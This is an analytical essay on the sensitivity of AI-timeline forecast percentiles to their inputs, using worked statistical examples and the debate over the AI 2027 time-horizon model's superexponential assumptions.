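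All these results treat the interval as lognormal, so lowering one end also lowers the median. A forecaster who thinks two-month doublings have become more plausible may still consider five months the best central estimate. If she stretches the lower half of the distribution down to 2 months and leaves the upper half alone, the 10th percentile of the arrival date moves nearly 5 months earlier, the median nearly 2 months earlier, and the 90th percentile hardly at all. Under the lognormal, the 10th percentile moves by about the same amount, but the median moves more than three times as far. Many models take only the ends of an interval as inputs, as Lifland and Jurkovic's did for most of their estimates, so a forecaster can easily lower an estimate's median by accident.

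Becoming less certain can also move the percentiles in opposite directions. If the interval for months per doubling widens from 2.5–10 to 2–12.5, its median remains 5. The forecast's 10th percentile falls by about 5 months, its median stays at 60 months and its 90th percentile rises by more than 29 months. Hong checks the identity on a simpler case of the same kind, a weighted sum of two independent, normally distributed quantities with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. As one weight increases from equality, the 10th percentile initially falls at a rate of 0.91 per unit of extra weight, the 90th rises at the same rate and the median doesn't move. Direct calculation and the average over runs both give these rates.

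Lowering the low end of months per doubling raises the chance of arrival within 27 months from 10% to 16%, and cutting the median by 20% raises it to 18%. But the chance of waiting more than 134 months, also 10% originally, falls to 5% when the median is cut and stays close to 10% when only the low end moves.

### Sums: each step's share of a percentile

Some forecasts add the lengths of consecutive steps instead of multiplying factors. If every run spends 1% less time on one step, runs where that step is long save more time. Each percentile of the arrival date then moves earlier by 1% of the step's average length among the runs that arrive at that date. Tasche (2000), in *Conditional Expectation as Quantile Derivative*, proved this for weighted sums in general and gave the conditions under which it holds.

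Suppose two independent steps have normally distributed durations, each averaging 20 months, with standard deviations of 3 and 4 months. The total averages 40 months with a standard deviation of √(9 + 16) = 5, so its 10th percentile is 40 − 1.2816 × 5 = 33.6 months. When the total is 33.6 months, the 6.4-month reduction from the mean is divided between the steps, on average, in proportion to their variances, 9 to 16.

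| | Average at the 10th percentile | Average at the median | Average at the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step with standard deviation 3 | 17.7 | 20 | 22.3 |
| Step with standard deviation 4 | 15.9 | 20 | 24.1 |
| Total | 33.6 | 40 | 46.4 |

Making the more uncertain step 10% shorter moves the 10th percentile of the arrival date 1.6 months earlier, the median 2.0 months and the 90th percentile 2.4 months. The same cut to the less uncertain step moves them 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2 months earlier. Cutting the more uncertain step has less effect on the 10th percentile because that step is usually short in runs that finish early, so 10% of it is less time.

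The averages in each column add up to the percentile, so each is a natural share of it. Banks use the same rule to decide how much of the capital they hold against losses to assign to each business. *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios* (Tasche, 2007) sets out the theory behind these shares, which are called Euler contributions. Under some technical conditions, they are the only shares that correctly indicate whether slightly expanding a business would improve the bank's overall return relative to its risk.

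By contrast, if a new tool takes exactly three months off a step in every run, every percentile of the total falls by three months. When the total is a product, a fixed change to one factor moves the percentiles by different amounts. In the two-factor example, removing one doubling from every run saves the time a doubling takes in that run, which is roughly 3 months at the 10th percentile, 5 at the median and 9 at the 90th.

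### Seven gaps to a superhuman coder

In Lifland and Jurkovic's second method, the seven gaps between mastery of RE-Bench and a superhuman coder form a sum of this type. Each gap ends at a milestone strictly harder than the one before, so the gaps come one after another. The table shows Lifland's estimates in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

| Gap | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
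|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon: completing long tasks | 2 | 18 | 144 |
| Engineering complexity: handling large codebases | 0.5 | 3 | 18 |
| Feedback loops: working without supplied tests | 0.8 | 6 | 45 |
| Parallel projects: handling several that interact | 0.5 | 1.4 | 4 |
| Specialisation: skills specific to frontier AI work | 0.5 | 1.7 | 6 |
| Cost and speed | 1 | 6.9 | 48 |
| Other gaps | 1 | 5.5 | 30 |
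| Total if all gaps move together perfectly | 6.3 | 42.5 | 295 |

The percentiles in the bottom row add up because the row is a limiting case, in which a run that draws the 10th percentile for one gap draws it for all of them. Tasche notes that the percentiles of such quantities, called co-monotonic, add exactly. Percentiles do not usually add, and if the gaps were independent, the 10th percentile of the total would be well above 6.3 months.

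In this limiting case, halving the feedback-loops gap removes 0.4 months from the 10th percentile, 3 from the median and 22.5 from the 90th. As shares of the total, these reductions are much closer, at 6%, 7% and 8%. The gap for parallel projects, which has a narrow interval, makes up 8% of the total at the 10th percentile but only 1% at the 90th. The time-horizon gap's share grows from about a third to nearly half over the same range.

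Forecasters can also disagree mostly about the middle of a sub-estimate's range. Two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch jointly estimated the feedback-loops gap at 18.3 months, with an 80% interval of 1.7 to 58. They pointed out that AI agents working on RE-Bench checked their scores about ten times as often as human experts, and that real projects seldom offer such a score to check. Lifland thought that an AI able to complete long projects would already have learned most of what it needs to work with vague goals. Replacing his estimate with theirs adds 12.3 months to the median total and 13 to the 90th percentile but less than one month to the 10th, so the disagreement matters little to someone interested only in early arrival.

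These figures show how a sum behaves, not how the published forecast would shift. The published model samples the gaps with a correlation of 0.7 instead of 1, and it lets AI speed up its own development as the gaps close. Lifland's median estimate is that algorithmic progress will be 8.5 times as fast as it otherwise would be by the time the superhuman coder arrives. Removing work that would take 22.5 months at the 2024 pace would therefore bring the arrival date forward by less than 22.5 calendar months in most runs.

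### Parallel requirements and alternative routes

Some milestones have several requirements that people can work on at the same time, and they arrive when the last requirement is met. Suppose there are two independent requirements with the same distribution, and each has a chance F of being met by a given date. The chance that both are met by then is F². The milestone's 10th percentile is the date at which F² = 0.10, so F = √0.10 ≈ 0.32, and that date is each requirement's 32nd percentile.

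If there are two alternative routes and either is enough, the earlier date counts. The chance that neither route has succeeded is (1 − F)². This equals 0.90 at the overall 10th percentile, so F = 1 − √0.90 = 0.05, which is each route's 5th percentile. (This is different from a mixture, in which the forecaster gives each scenario a weight and averages the distributions.)

The next table applies both rules to components that each have the distribution of the two-factor example.

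| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One component alone | 27 | 60 | 134 |
| Both required | 44 | 84 | 167 |
| Either sufficient | 22 | 43 | 81 |

Needing both components delays the 10th percentile by 17 months, even though neither has become harder. A forecaster who lists one requirement and forgets another of the same difficulty will therefore put the 10th percentile much too early.

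If one component's times all fall by 20%, the early, middle and late percentiles of the "both required" forecast fall by 4.4, 8.1 and 15 months. This is about half as much as if both components had improved, because the other component finishes last in about half of the runs that land on each percentile.

When requirements have different timing distributions, they can determine different percentiles of the arrival date. Suppose a company needs both an AI system, whose timing follows the two-factor example, and a data centre that takes exactly 48 months to build. The AI system has a 36% chance of being ready within 48 months, so the data centre determines the 10th percentile, at 48 months, and the AI system determines the median, at 60 months, and the 90th percentile, at 134 months. Building the data centre in 40 months would bring the 10th percentile forward by 8 months and leave the other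 two unchanged. Cutting the AI system's months per doubling by 20% would leave the 10th percentile unchanged but bring the median forward by 12 months and the 90th percentile by 27.

If the company could use either the AI system or another solution that takes exactly 48 months, the percentiles would be 27, 48 and 48 months. The 20% cut in months per doubling would instead bring only the 10th percentile forward, by 5 months, and leave the others at 48.

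Whether the seven gaps are crossed in order or at the same time can determine whether shortening one of them reduces the total at all. Lifland and Jurkovic defined the gaps so that they have to be crossed in order. If companies could instead work on all seven at once, and the gaps still moved together perfectly, the total would equal the largest gap. The time-horizon gap is the largest in every column, so the total would be 2, 18 and 144 months instead of 6.3, 42.5 and 295. Halving the feedback-loops gap would then save no time at any of these percentiles.

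### The criticality index

Project planners face the same problem when tasks run in parallel. The longest chain of dependent tasks, called the critical path, determines when a project finishes. When durations are uncertain, different runs can have different critical paths. Wan and Fu (2020), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Arc Criticalities in Stochastic Activity Networks*, define a task's criticality as the probability that the task is on the critical path.

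One example is a small project with five tasks. Tasks 1, 3 and 5 form one chain, tasks 2 and 5 another, and tasks 1 and 4 a third. In one run, the tasks take 5, 10, 6, 3 and 1 months respectively (the unit is arbitrary), so the chains take 12, 11 and 8 months and the project takes 12. Shortening task 1 from 5 months to 4 shortens the project to 11 months. Shortening it further saves nothing, because tasks 2 and 5 still take 11 months together.

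An extra day on a task delays a run by one day if the task is on the critical path, and otherwise not at all. The average delay over all runs therefore equals the task's criticality. *Sensitivity Analysis and Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Stochastic Activity Networks* (Wan, Fu and Marcus, 2021) uses this result for the average completion time. The result applies when the change adds the same amount of time in every run. If the change is proportional, runs in which the task takes longer have more weight in the average.

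The quantile-sensitivity identity gives the effect of a change on a percentile as the average effect over the runs that land on that percentile, rather than over all runs. If a task takes an extra day, the 10th percentile moves later by one day times the share of runs at that percentile in which the task is critical. In the data-centre example, construction is critical in 36% of all runs, but in every run that lands on the 10th percentile and in none that lands on the median or the 90th. An analyst who saw only the 36% figure would badly underestimate how much faster construction could advance the early dates.

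Criticality also gives little indication of why a task is critical. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, warns in the *Prioritizing Risks* section of its scheduling guide that a task may often be on the critical path only because a risk affects some other task on the same path. GAO recommends removing one risk from the simulation, rerunning it and comparing the finish dates at a chosen percentile. In its house-construction example, removing the risk of an incomplete design brings the 80th percentile forward by 22 days, from April 23 to April 1, 2026. With that risk gone, removing the risk that machines are unavailable saves another 9 days. The analyst repeats the procedure after each removal because the critical path may have changed.

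GAO's *Conducting a Schedule Risk Analysis* describes a project whose simulated completion dates were much later than the official one. The Department of Veterans Affairs had to finish a medical centre in Las Vegas by August 29, 2011, on a schedule of 6,098 activities. GAO's simulation gave less than a 1% chance of completion by October 20, 2011, and a median completion date of March 1, 2012. The department accepted the building on December 14, 2011, more than three months after the official date. That was between the 5th and 10th percentiles of the simulation, so it was earlier than at least 90% of the simulated outcomes. With only one project, we can't tell whether GAO's estimates were too pessimistic or the builders were lucky.

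The number of components matters as well as their timing. With ten independent, identical components, the overall 10th percentile is each component's 79th percentile if all ten are required (0.10^(1/10) = 0.79), but its 1st percentile if they are alternative routes (1 − 0.90^(1/10) = 0.01). An 80% interval for each route doesn't specify the 1st percentile, so the early part of the overall forecast depends heavily on the shape that the model assumes outside the interval. The effect is smaller if the routes share obstacles. If the routes were perfectly correlated, the overall 10th percentile would equal each route's 10th percentile, however many routes there were.

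## Why one scenario can fix the early percentiles

A forecaster who does not know whether AI progress will keep a steady pace or speed up can model both possibilities, give each a weight, and average the two distributions. The result is a mixture. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a weight of 45% on the fast scenario means that 45% of runs follow it. The chance of arrival by a given date is

F = w × F_fast + (1 − w) × F_slow

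where w is the weight on the fast scenario, and F_fast and F_slow are the chances of arrival by that date within each scenario.

This averaging applies to probabilities, not percentiles. Suppose the slow scenario gives no chance of arrival by the overall 10th percentile. F_slow is then zero at that date, so the fast scenario supplies the whole 10%, and F_fast = 0.10 ÷ w, no matter how much later the slow scenario's arrivals come. If the fast scenario's weight is 0.45, F_fast is 0.22, so the overall 10th percentile is the fast scenario's 22nd percentile. If the weight is 0.25, it is the fast scenario's 40th.

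In this example with invented numbers, the arrival date is equally likely to fall anywhere between 12 and 36 months from now in the fast scenario, and anywhere between 48 and 168 months from now in the slow scenario.

| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 0.45 on the fast scenario | 17 | 59 | 146 |
| Same weight, fast scenario 3 months earlier | 14 | 59 | 146 |
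| Same weight, slow scenario 12 months later | 17 | 71 | 158 |
| Weight of 0.25 on the fast scenario | 22 | 88 | 152 |

The overall 10th percentile is the fast scenario's 22nd percentile, or 12 + 0.222 × 24 = 17 months. The fast scenario accounts for 45 of the 50 percentage points needed to reach the median, and the other 5 come from the slow scenario's 55. The overall median is therefore the slow scenario's 9th percentile, or 48 + 0.091 × 120 = 59 months. Halving the slow scenario's uncertainty or adding a decade to its later dates would not move the overall 10th percentile.

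### The effect of a small change in the weight

The quantile-sensitivity identity does not cover weights, because raising one makes some runs jump between scenarios. A direct derivation is short, though. Let q be the percentile in question. Raising w by a small amount dw adds (F_fast − F_slow) × dw to the chance of arrival by q. The percentile then has to move earlier until the chance is back where it was. How far it moves depends on the overall density f, which is the probability of arrival per month around q:

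dq/dw = −[F_fast(q) − F_slow(q)] ÷ f(q)

By the median date in the example, the probability of arrival is 100% in the fast scenario and 9% in the slow one, a difference of 0.91. The probability density there is 0.55 ÷ 120 = 0.0046 per month. Adding one percentage point of weight to the fast scenario therefore brings the median forward by 0.01 × 0.91 ÷ 0.0046, or about two months. At the 10th percentile, the difference is only 0.22 and the density is four times as high, so the same change brings that percentile forward by only about four days.

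The fast scenario fixes the 10th percentile, but changing its weight moves the median far more than the 10th percentile. Forecasters tend to choose round numbers for weights, and few could say why they chose 45% rather than 40%. In the example, that choice moves the median by nine months.

The formula holds only for small changes. It predicts a 40-month delay to the median when the weight is cut from 0.45 to 0.25, whereas the table shows 29 months. It also fails where the distribution has a gap. When the weight falls from 0.11 to 0.09, the fast scenario can no longer account for 10% of the total probability on its own, and the 10th percentile jumps from 34 months to 49.

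### Steady and accelerating doublings

The time-horizon method in Lifland and Jurkovic's April 2025 forecast is a mixture of this kind, with Lifland's weights of 45% on exponential, 45% on superexponential and 10% on slowing growth. If n is the number of doublings needed and T is the length of the first one, exponential growth takes

n × T

months. With superexponential growth each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the total is T + 0.9T + 0.81T and so on for n terms, which adds up to

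T × (1 − 0.9^n) ÷ 0.1

Because 0.9^n is always positive, the total time for n doublings stays below 10T. If T is 4.5 months, any number of doublings takes less than 45 months. A time horizon that starts at 15 minutes reaches about five working years after 36 months and about 470 working years after 40.5 months. It becomes infinite at 45 months, and the formula has no meaning for later dates.

The next table applies both formulas with T at 4.5 months. It leaves out the model's other adjustments.

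| Starting horizon | Required horizon | Doublings | Exponential (months) | Superexponential (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 10 working years | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
| 15 minutes | 250 hours | 10.0 | 45 | 29 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 working years | 52.1 | 234 | 45 |

The first two rows use Lifland's and Jurkovic's medians for the required horizon, which differ by a factor of 80. That difference moves the arrival date by 28 months under exponential growth but only eight months under superexponential growth. This partly explains why both forecasters' medians fell in 2027 even though they disagreed so much about what a superhuman coder has to be able to do.

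Lifland's own uncertainty about the requirement also matters less in the superexponential scenario. Across his 80% interval of one month to 1,200 years, the exponential time runs from 42 to 104 months and the superexponential time from 28 to 41. The interval for the doubling time, 2.5 to 9 months, moves the superexponential time much more, from 21 months to 74. Arrival also depends heavily on the 10% rate. If each doubling took 5% less time than the one before, 16.3 doublings would take 51 months instead of 37, and at 15% they would take 28.

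### The 10th percentile of the AI 2027 model

A rough numerical calculation shows how these pieces combine. It uses Lifland's three weights and his intervals for the doubling time and the required horizon, and again leaves out the other adjustments. (A lognormal distribution with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 has a median of 4.7 rather than 4.5, so the times are slightly longer than in the table above.)

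| Starting horizon | 10th percentile (months) | Median (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 23 | 55 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 32 | 138 |

When the forecast starts from 15 minutes, about four-fifths of the runs that arrive before the 10th percentile are superexponential. The rest are mostly exponential runs that drew short doubling times and an easy requirement. The overall 10th percentile is therefore the superexponential scenario's 18th percentile, rather than the 22nd that the simple rule gives. When the forecast starts from 15 nanoseconds, exponential runs take about 20 years and almost never arrive early, so the simple rule holds.

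Making the starting horizon 60 billion times shorter delays the median by seven years but the 10th percentile by only nine months. Shortening the median doubling time from 4.7 months to 3.4 would cancel those nine months. With the 15-minute starting horizon, moving 20 percentage points of weight from superexponential to exponential growth would delay the 10th percentile by about three months and the median by about ten.

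AI-assisted research then shortens the wait in every run. The model speeds up algorithmic progress as AI covers more of the distance to a superhuman coder, and assumes that the other half of progress, which comes from computing power, is unaffected. At Lifland's median estimates, the multiplier on algorithmic progress rises from about 1.1 to 8.5. As the April code applied it, the multiplier roughly halves the wait in both exponential and superexponential runs. The exponential runs therefore also accelerate in calendar time, and more of them arrive early than the first formula implies.

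### The dispute over the starting horizon

In the weeks after publication, a reader named Peter Johnson ran the model's code with altered inputs and reported that the forecast hardly depended on the length of task that AI could already do. He attributed this mainly to the ceiling on superexponential growth. Because the doubling time's interval was 2.5 to 9 months, the ceiling would usually lie between 25 and 90 months whatever else the forecasters assumed. Johnson argued that the superexponential runs, which had 40–45% of the weight, determined every percentile from the 5th to the median. The research multipliers then compressed the dates further, and the model put no limit on the chips and AI labour that this faster research would need.

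One of Johnson's tests compared starting horizons of 15 milliseconds and four hours in superexponential runs only. At median inputs, the formula gives 44 and 33 months, a difference of 11 months for a nearly million-fold change. With exponential growth, the difference would be 89 months. The ceiling is the time that ten doublings of constant length would take. Infinitely many superexponential doublings fit into it because each is shorter than the last. Johnson went too far in describing the ceiling as a jump to infinity within ten doublings, which is only a 1,024-fold increase. Ten superexponential doublings take 29 months and bring the horizon to 256 hours.

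Lifland first replied that the forecast did respond to the starting horizon, since the medians in Johnson's graph ranged from 2027 to 2035 depending on it. The most likely year stayed around 2027 or 2028, but Lifland thought this was reasonable because, in the model, investment and the growth of research staff slow down around 2029. He also thought it was reasonable that the 10th percentiles were similar, given the possibility of superexponential growth.

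Another reader asked whether it made sense to give a 10% chance of a superhuman coder within a year if today's AI could do only 15 nanoseconds of work. Lifland conceded that the model gave unreasonable results when the starting horizon was very low. He said he would give aggressive superexponential growth a much lower chance from such a start, so the forecasters had in effect set its probability only for the present horizon.

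Johnson also objected to the evidence for the 45%. METR had found a doubling time of about 3.5 months since 2024, compared with seven months since 2019, and the forecasters cited this as a sign of superexponential growth. But the model separately assumed that AI was already speeding up research, which could explain the same change. Johnson argued that using the change to justify both assumptions counted it twice. Lifland replied, correctly, that the two mechanisms were distinct and that both belonged in the model. This does not answer the objection, because the observed speed-up could still be evidence for only one of them, or partly for each.

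In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a much longer critique. In it, titotal repeated the 15-nanosecond test, crediting a Reddit user with the idea. The most likely arrival date was still around the middle of 2026, and the median was 2035. titotal pointed out that the date at which the horizon becomes infinite depends only on the doubling time and the 10% rate, not on the starting horizon or the requirement. The April model included no uncertainty in the 10% rate.

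The peak and the median in that test seem to support opposite conclusions about whether the forecast is sensitive to its start. Lifland's published median was August 2027, and changing the start moved it by about eight years, so the median is clearly sensitive. But superexponential runs from any low start cluster just before their ceilings, whereas exponential runs spread over decades, so the peak stays with the superexponential runs even when more than half the runs fall elsewhere.

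### Where the acceleration begins

The fullest reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, December 2025), accepts that the ceiling does not depend on the starting horizon but argues that the test should also have changed the length of the first doubling. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, their length should depend on the horizon AI has reached, not on the date when the simulation starts. An AI with a horizon of nanoseconds would be much earlier on the same curve, where doublings take far longer. Anyone lowering the starting horizon should therefore lengthen the first doubling enough that a doubling still takes the original time once the horizon reaches 15 minutes.

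They make the same point by looking forwards. Someone forecasting from a 100-year horizon, after a long period of acceleration, would observe very short doubling times. It would be strange to keep those doubling times while resetting the horizon to 15 minutes.

There are 35.8 doublings between 15 nanoseconds and 15 minutes. With this correction, each takes 1 ÷ 0.9 times as long as the next, so the first would take 4.5 ÷ 0.9^35.8, or about 196 months. Reaching ten working years from 15 nanoseconds would then take 162 years, compared with less than four years in the uncorrected model and about 20 with exponential growth. The gap between four years and 162 comes entirely from what the analyst holds fixed, though neither is a sensible forecast for an imaginary AI.

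The same choice also matters for realistic changes to the inputs. Suppose METR had overestimated the starting horizon and the true figure was 7.5 minutes, so that growth needed one more doubling. Exponential growth would take 4.5 months longer. The April model's superexponential growth would take only 0.8 months longer, because the model would restart the acceleration from the lower horizon and so add the extra doubling at the end, when doublings are fastest. With the correction, the extra doubling comes at the start, when doublings are slowest, and takes five months. The nanosecond test therefore exposed a fault that also affects ordinary inputs, although it changes those results by months rather than decades.

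### The May 2025 changes and the switch-off tests

Lifland had already changed the model on 7 May, and he credited Johnson with suggesting or inspiring the changes. In the new version, described in the appendix to Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast, superexponential growth starts immediately in only 25% of runs. In most of the others it can start later, and becomes more likely to as the time horizon gets longer. According to titotal's reading of the code, about 90% of runs eventually become superexponential.

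If the acceleration starts after k doublings, the total time is

k × T + T × (1 − 0.9^(n−k)) ÷ 0.1

At T = 4.5, a run that begins to accelerate after five doublings, at a horizon of eight hours, takes 54 months to reach ten working years, compared with 37 months for immediate acceleration and 73 months for none. Its ceiling is also later, at 67.5 months. If only the immediately accelerating runs could arrive early, cutting their weight from 0.45 to 0.25 would move the overall 10th percentile from the 22nd percentile of those runs to the 40th. The real shift is smaller because the delayed runs can also arrive fairly early.

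titotal found the delayed start arbitrary, since the recent speed-up in METR's data could hardly support a model in which growth was still exponential. Lifland's reason was conceptual. He thought that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks would be much easier than going from one day to ten, but was less sure that going from one week to ten would be. On that view, the case for acceleration gets stronger as the horizon grows.

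The schedule of probabilities still begins at the present horizon by default. In an appendix, Lifland tells users who lower the starting horizon to extend the schedule too, so the program does not correct the nanosecond test automatically. The update also made the 10% rate uncertain, which moved the medians by only about a month. The early percentiles may have moved more, because extra uncertainty can shift them without moving the median.

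The appendix also contains the kind of test Johnson had wanted from the start. Lifland distinguished two sources of superexponential growth. The first is "inherent" and comes from longer horizons becoming easier to double, while the second is the speed-up from AI-assisted research. He compared the model with versions that lacked the first source, the second, or both. He also compared runs in which inherent acceleration always starts immediately with runs in which it never happens.

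Removing both sources together is important because either can partly make up for the loss of the other. Removing them one at a time would miss this interaction.

Lifland found that inherent acceleration mattered much more in the time-horizon method than in the method that adds up gaps after RE-Bench, where horizon growth determines only part of the total. AI-assisted research mattered in both. He reported that removing all inherent acceleration made a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 significantly less likely, but the probability stayed above 10%. The 10th percentile therefore still fell before the end of 2027, even without the scenario that Johnson blamed for the early date.

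Outsiders who tested the effect of research speed-ups in the original gap-based model got different results. One commenter removed the speed-ups and found a median of March 2031, a little over two years later than the published one. titotal found that the median moved four years later, while the most likely date stayed the same. Both results show that the speed-ups matter a lot to the median, and titotal's is another case in which the peak doesn't show the effect.

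### What it means when an input has no effect

A model can be correct even if changing one of its inputs has no effect on the result. In the data-centre example, construction determined the 10th percentile, so a model that moved that percentile in response to slightly faster AI progress would be wrong. If each doubling really does take 10% less time than the last, the exact requirement for a superhuman coder matters little, because past a certain point AI would pass every candidate threshold within months.

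The April model's 10th percentile barely responded to the starting horizon because it depended heavily on other judgements, such as the doubling time, the 10% rate and the weight on superexponential growth. Its stability is therefore not evidence that the forecast as a whole is robust. Johnson was right that a forecast should put such assumptions where readers will see them, and Lifland accepted that the writeup could have given superexponential growth more prominence. But Johnson was wrong to claim that no other parameter contributed meaningfully to the main result. The doubling time scales every arrival in both formulas, and the required horizon matters a great deal in the exponential runs, which make up 45% of the forecast.

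Nobody thinks that AI in 2025 had a horizon of 15 nanoseconds, so the extreme test is a poor guide to how much the forecast should move when METR revises a measurement. titotal separately criticised the forecasters for treating the 15-minute starting horizon as exact. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that adding uncertainty there was plausible but would not change the result much. Under the formulas, an error of a factor of two moves the arrival date by about five months at most, which supports their reply. Changing the first doubling by two weeks in the superexponential scenario has roughly the same effect. The extreme test is useful for finding which quantities the model links, and here it showed that the acceleration depended on simulated time instead of AI's abilities.

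Someone who disputes the early percentiles should therefore argue about whether and how quickly doublings will get shorter. Data can resolve little of this, because titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's measurements almost equally well, and by 2030 one reached an infinite horizon while the other reached a horizon of a few months. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that many different lines fit the data. The superexponential runs of their April model had matched past horizons poorly, mostly because of a coding error. Fixing the error made those runs match much better and the exponential runs match worse, but they called the good fit largely luck, since they had not tested it before publication.

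The remaining arguments are conceptual. Lifland and Kokotajlo argue that an AI better than humans at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, because METR defines horizons by how long tasks take humans. If AI reaches that point with a finite amount of computing power and research, the horizon's growth has to become superexponential at some stage. They also argue that planning, breaking down problems and correcting mistakes help with long tasks of every kind, whereas short tasks depend more on separate pieces of knowledge.

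titotal doubted that this carries over to language models, which learn from examples, since tutorials for week-long jobs are far more common than for year-long ones. The 10% rule is also quite specific. With 20 working days in a month, it implies that going from one-month to two-month tasks takes 63% as long as going from one-day to two-day tasks, and neither side had a measurement to check that against.

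Even if the horizon eventually becomes infinite, it doesn't follow that acceleration starts now. Lifland's intuition, from his experience with coding projects, is that acceleration becomes substantial when horizons are somewhere between weeks and months long. The early percentiles depend much more on when this happens than on whether the horizon ever becomes infinite.

In the AXRP podcast interview *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the original 10% rate was a crude value that had seemed roughly reasonable. He now puts about 90% on superexponential growth, with a wide range for its strength that includes growth barely faster than exponential. Raising the weight from 45% to 90% does not by itself make early arrival twice as likely, because a run in which each doubling needs only 1% less progress than the last behaves almost like an exponential one. Interviewer Daniel Filan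 asked whether someone with different intuitions could fit the past just as well and put the infinite horizon in 2045 instead of 2027. Lifland answered that this problem was unavoidable until forecasters found a trend with more agreement on how to extend it.

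## When changing one estimate should change others

Lifland conceded that anyone who starts the time-horizon model at 15 nanoseconds should also assign a lower probability to rapid acceleration. Sub-estimates are often related like this, so an analyst who changes one has to decide whether to change others too, depending on what the first change represents.

Suppose a forecaster expects each doubling of some AI ability to take five months, then lowers the figure to four. If she lowers it because a company bought more chips, her estimate of how many doublings the milestone requires should stay the same, because the purchase speeds up progress without revealing anything about how hard the work is. If she lowers it because new measurements show that doublings have been taking four months all along, she has learned something about that difficulty. The remaining work may also be easier than she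 thought, so she should probably expect to need fewer doublings.

One-at-a-time analysis changes one sub-estimate and holds the others fixed. This works for estimating what more chips would do. But if the sub-estimates are related, it gives the wrong answer for how far the forecast should move when the next measurement is low, because that measurement should change the related sub-estimates too.

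### The two-factor example with a correlation

So far the two factors have been independent. Suppose instead that their logarithms have a correlation of 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, so that when one factor turns out high the other tends to be high as well. The variance of the sum of two correlated quantities has an extra term, which is twice the correlation times both standard deviations:

variance = 0.316² + 0.541² + 2 × 0.5 × 0.316 × 0.541 = 0.100 + 0.293 + 0.171 = 0.564

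The log standard deviation of months to arrival therefore rises from 0.627 to √0.564 = 0.751. The median stays at 60 months. Dividing and multiplying it by e^(1.2816 × 0.751) = 2.62 gives 10th and 90th percentiles of 23 and 157 months, compared with 27 and 134 before.

Now let the forecaster learn that months per doubling are 20% lower than she thought. When one lognormal factor changes by some ratio, the median of the other changes by that ratio raised to a power:

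power = correlation × (log standard deviation of the other factor ÷ log standard deviation of the factor learned about)

The power is 0.5 × 0.316 ÷ 0.541 = 0.292, and 0.8^0.292 is 0.937. The median number of doublings therefore falls from 12 to 11.2, and the median arrival time becomes 4 × 11.2 = 45 months. If she had only set the value and left the median number of doublings at 12, the median arrival time would be 4 × 12 = 48 months.

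| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | 27 | 60 | 134 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 23 | 60 | 157 |
| Months per doubling set 20% lower | 18 | 48 | 126 |
| Months per doubling learned to be 20% lower | 17 | 45 | 118 |

The last two rows keep the correlation and leave her as unsure about months per doubling as before. If she learned that the figure was exactly four months, her 80% interval for arrival would be 32 to 64 months. If a company's purchases fixed the figure at exactly four months, the interval would be 32 to 72 months.

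Learning about the number of doublings needed has a larger effect. If the forecaster sets that number 20% lower, she also gets 48 months, but if she learns that it is 20% lower, she gets about 40, because her median for months per doubling then falls from 5 to 4.1. She was fairly sure about the number of doublings, so a 20% error in it is more surprising and a stronger sign that her other estimate is wrong.

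The correlation can also be negative. AI might be improving quickly on a benchmark because companies train on similar tasks. A given score would then mean less, and the milestone would be more doublings away. At a correlation of −0.5, the 80% interval narrows to 33–110 months, and learning that doublings take 20% less time lowers the median only to 51 months. Few forecasters have data that would show whether such a correlation is positive or negative, let alone how strong it is.

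In *Cascade Sensitivity Measures*, Pesenti, Millossovich and Tsanakas (2021) developed a measure for inputs that depend on each other. They argue that a change to one such input should change the others, so the measure adds these indirect effects to the direct one. A later paper, *Differential Quantile-Based Sensitivity in Discontinuous Models*, applies this measure to percentiles alongside "marginal" sensitivity, which holds the other inputs fixed. The two measures agree when the inputs are independent, but otherwise the cascade measure implicitly treats the statistical relationship as causal, with the changed input as the cause.

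Two estimates in a timeline forecast are often related without one causing the other. For example, fast doublings and a nearby milestone could both result from AI research being easier than people think. A forecaster who measures one should then revise both, but a company that spends money to speed up doublings doesn't reduce the number needed to reach the milestone. If the forecaster learns that doublings are fast because of a temporary surge in spending, she also has little reason to change her estimate of that number.

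### Correlated estimates in published models

The largest published example is in Lifland and Jurkovic's second method, where the gaps between RE-Bench and a superhuman coder have a correlation of 0.7. Without the time-horizon gap, which they simulated separately, Lifland's medians for the other six gaps add up to 24.5 months. Setting only the feedback-loops gap to its 10th percentile, 0.8 months instead of the median of 6, reduces the total to 19.3 months.

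Learning that the gap is 0.8 months does far more. With a correlation of 0.7 between the logarithms, each of the other gaps moves 70% of the way, on the log scale, from its median to its own 10th percentile. Engineering complexity falls from 3 months to 0.9, cost and speed from 6.9 to 1.8, and the six medians now add up to about 6.5 months. So setting the value saves 5 months and learning it saves 18. (These are sums of medians at the 2024 pace of progress, not the published model's own output.)

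Lifland probably would not revise so much. He based the cost-and-speed gap on data about how quickly AI abilities get cheaper, and finding that AI copes well without supplied tests is weak evidence about prices. Using a single correlation for all the gaps is a reasonable way to widen the spread of the total, but a poor way to judge how much a change in one gap's estimate should change another's.

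The AI Futures Model also correlates the parameters for how quickly AI gets better at coding with those for how quickly it gets better at research taste, meaning the ability to choose promising research directions and experiments. In 17% of runs with Lifland's parameters, progress after AI takes over AI research accelerates at least as strongly as in the median case of the AI 2027 model. The share is 35% among runs in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, so on this model, someone who learned that the coder would arrive that year should roughly double their estimate of the chance of such an acceleration. Part of the increase comes from the built-in correlation and part from parameters that speed up research both before and after the superhuman coder arrives.

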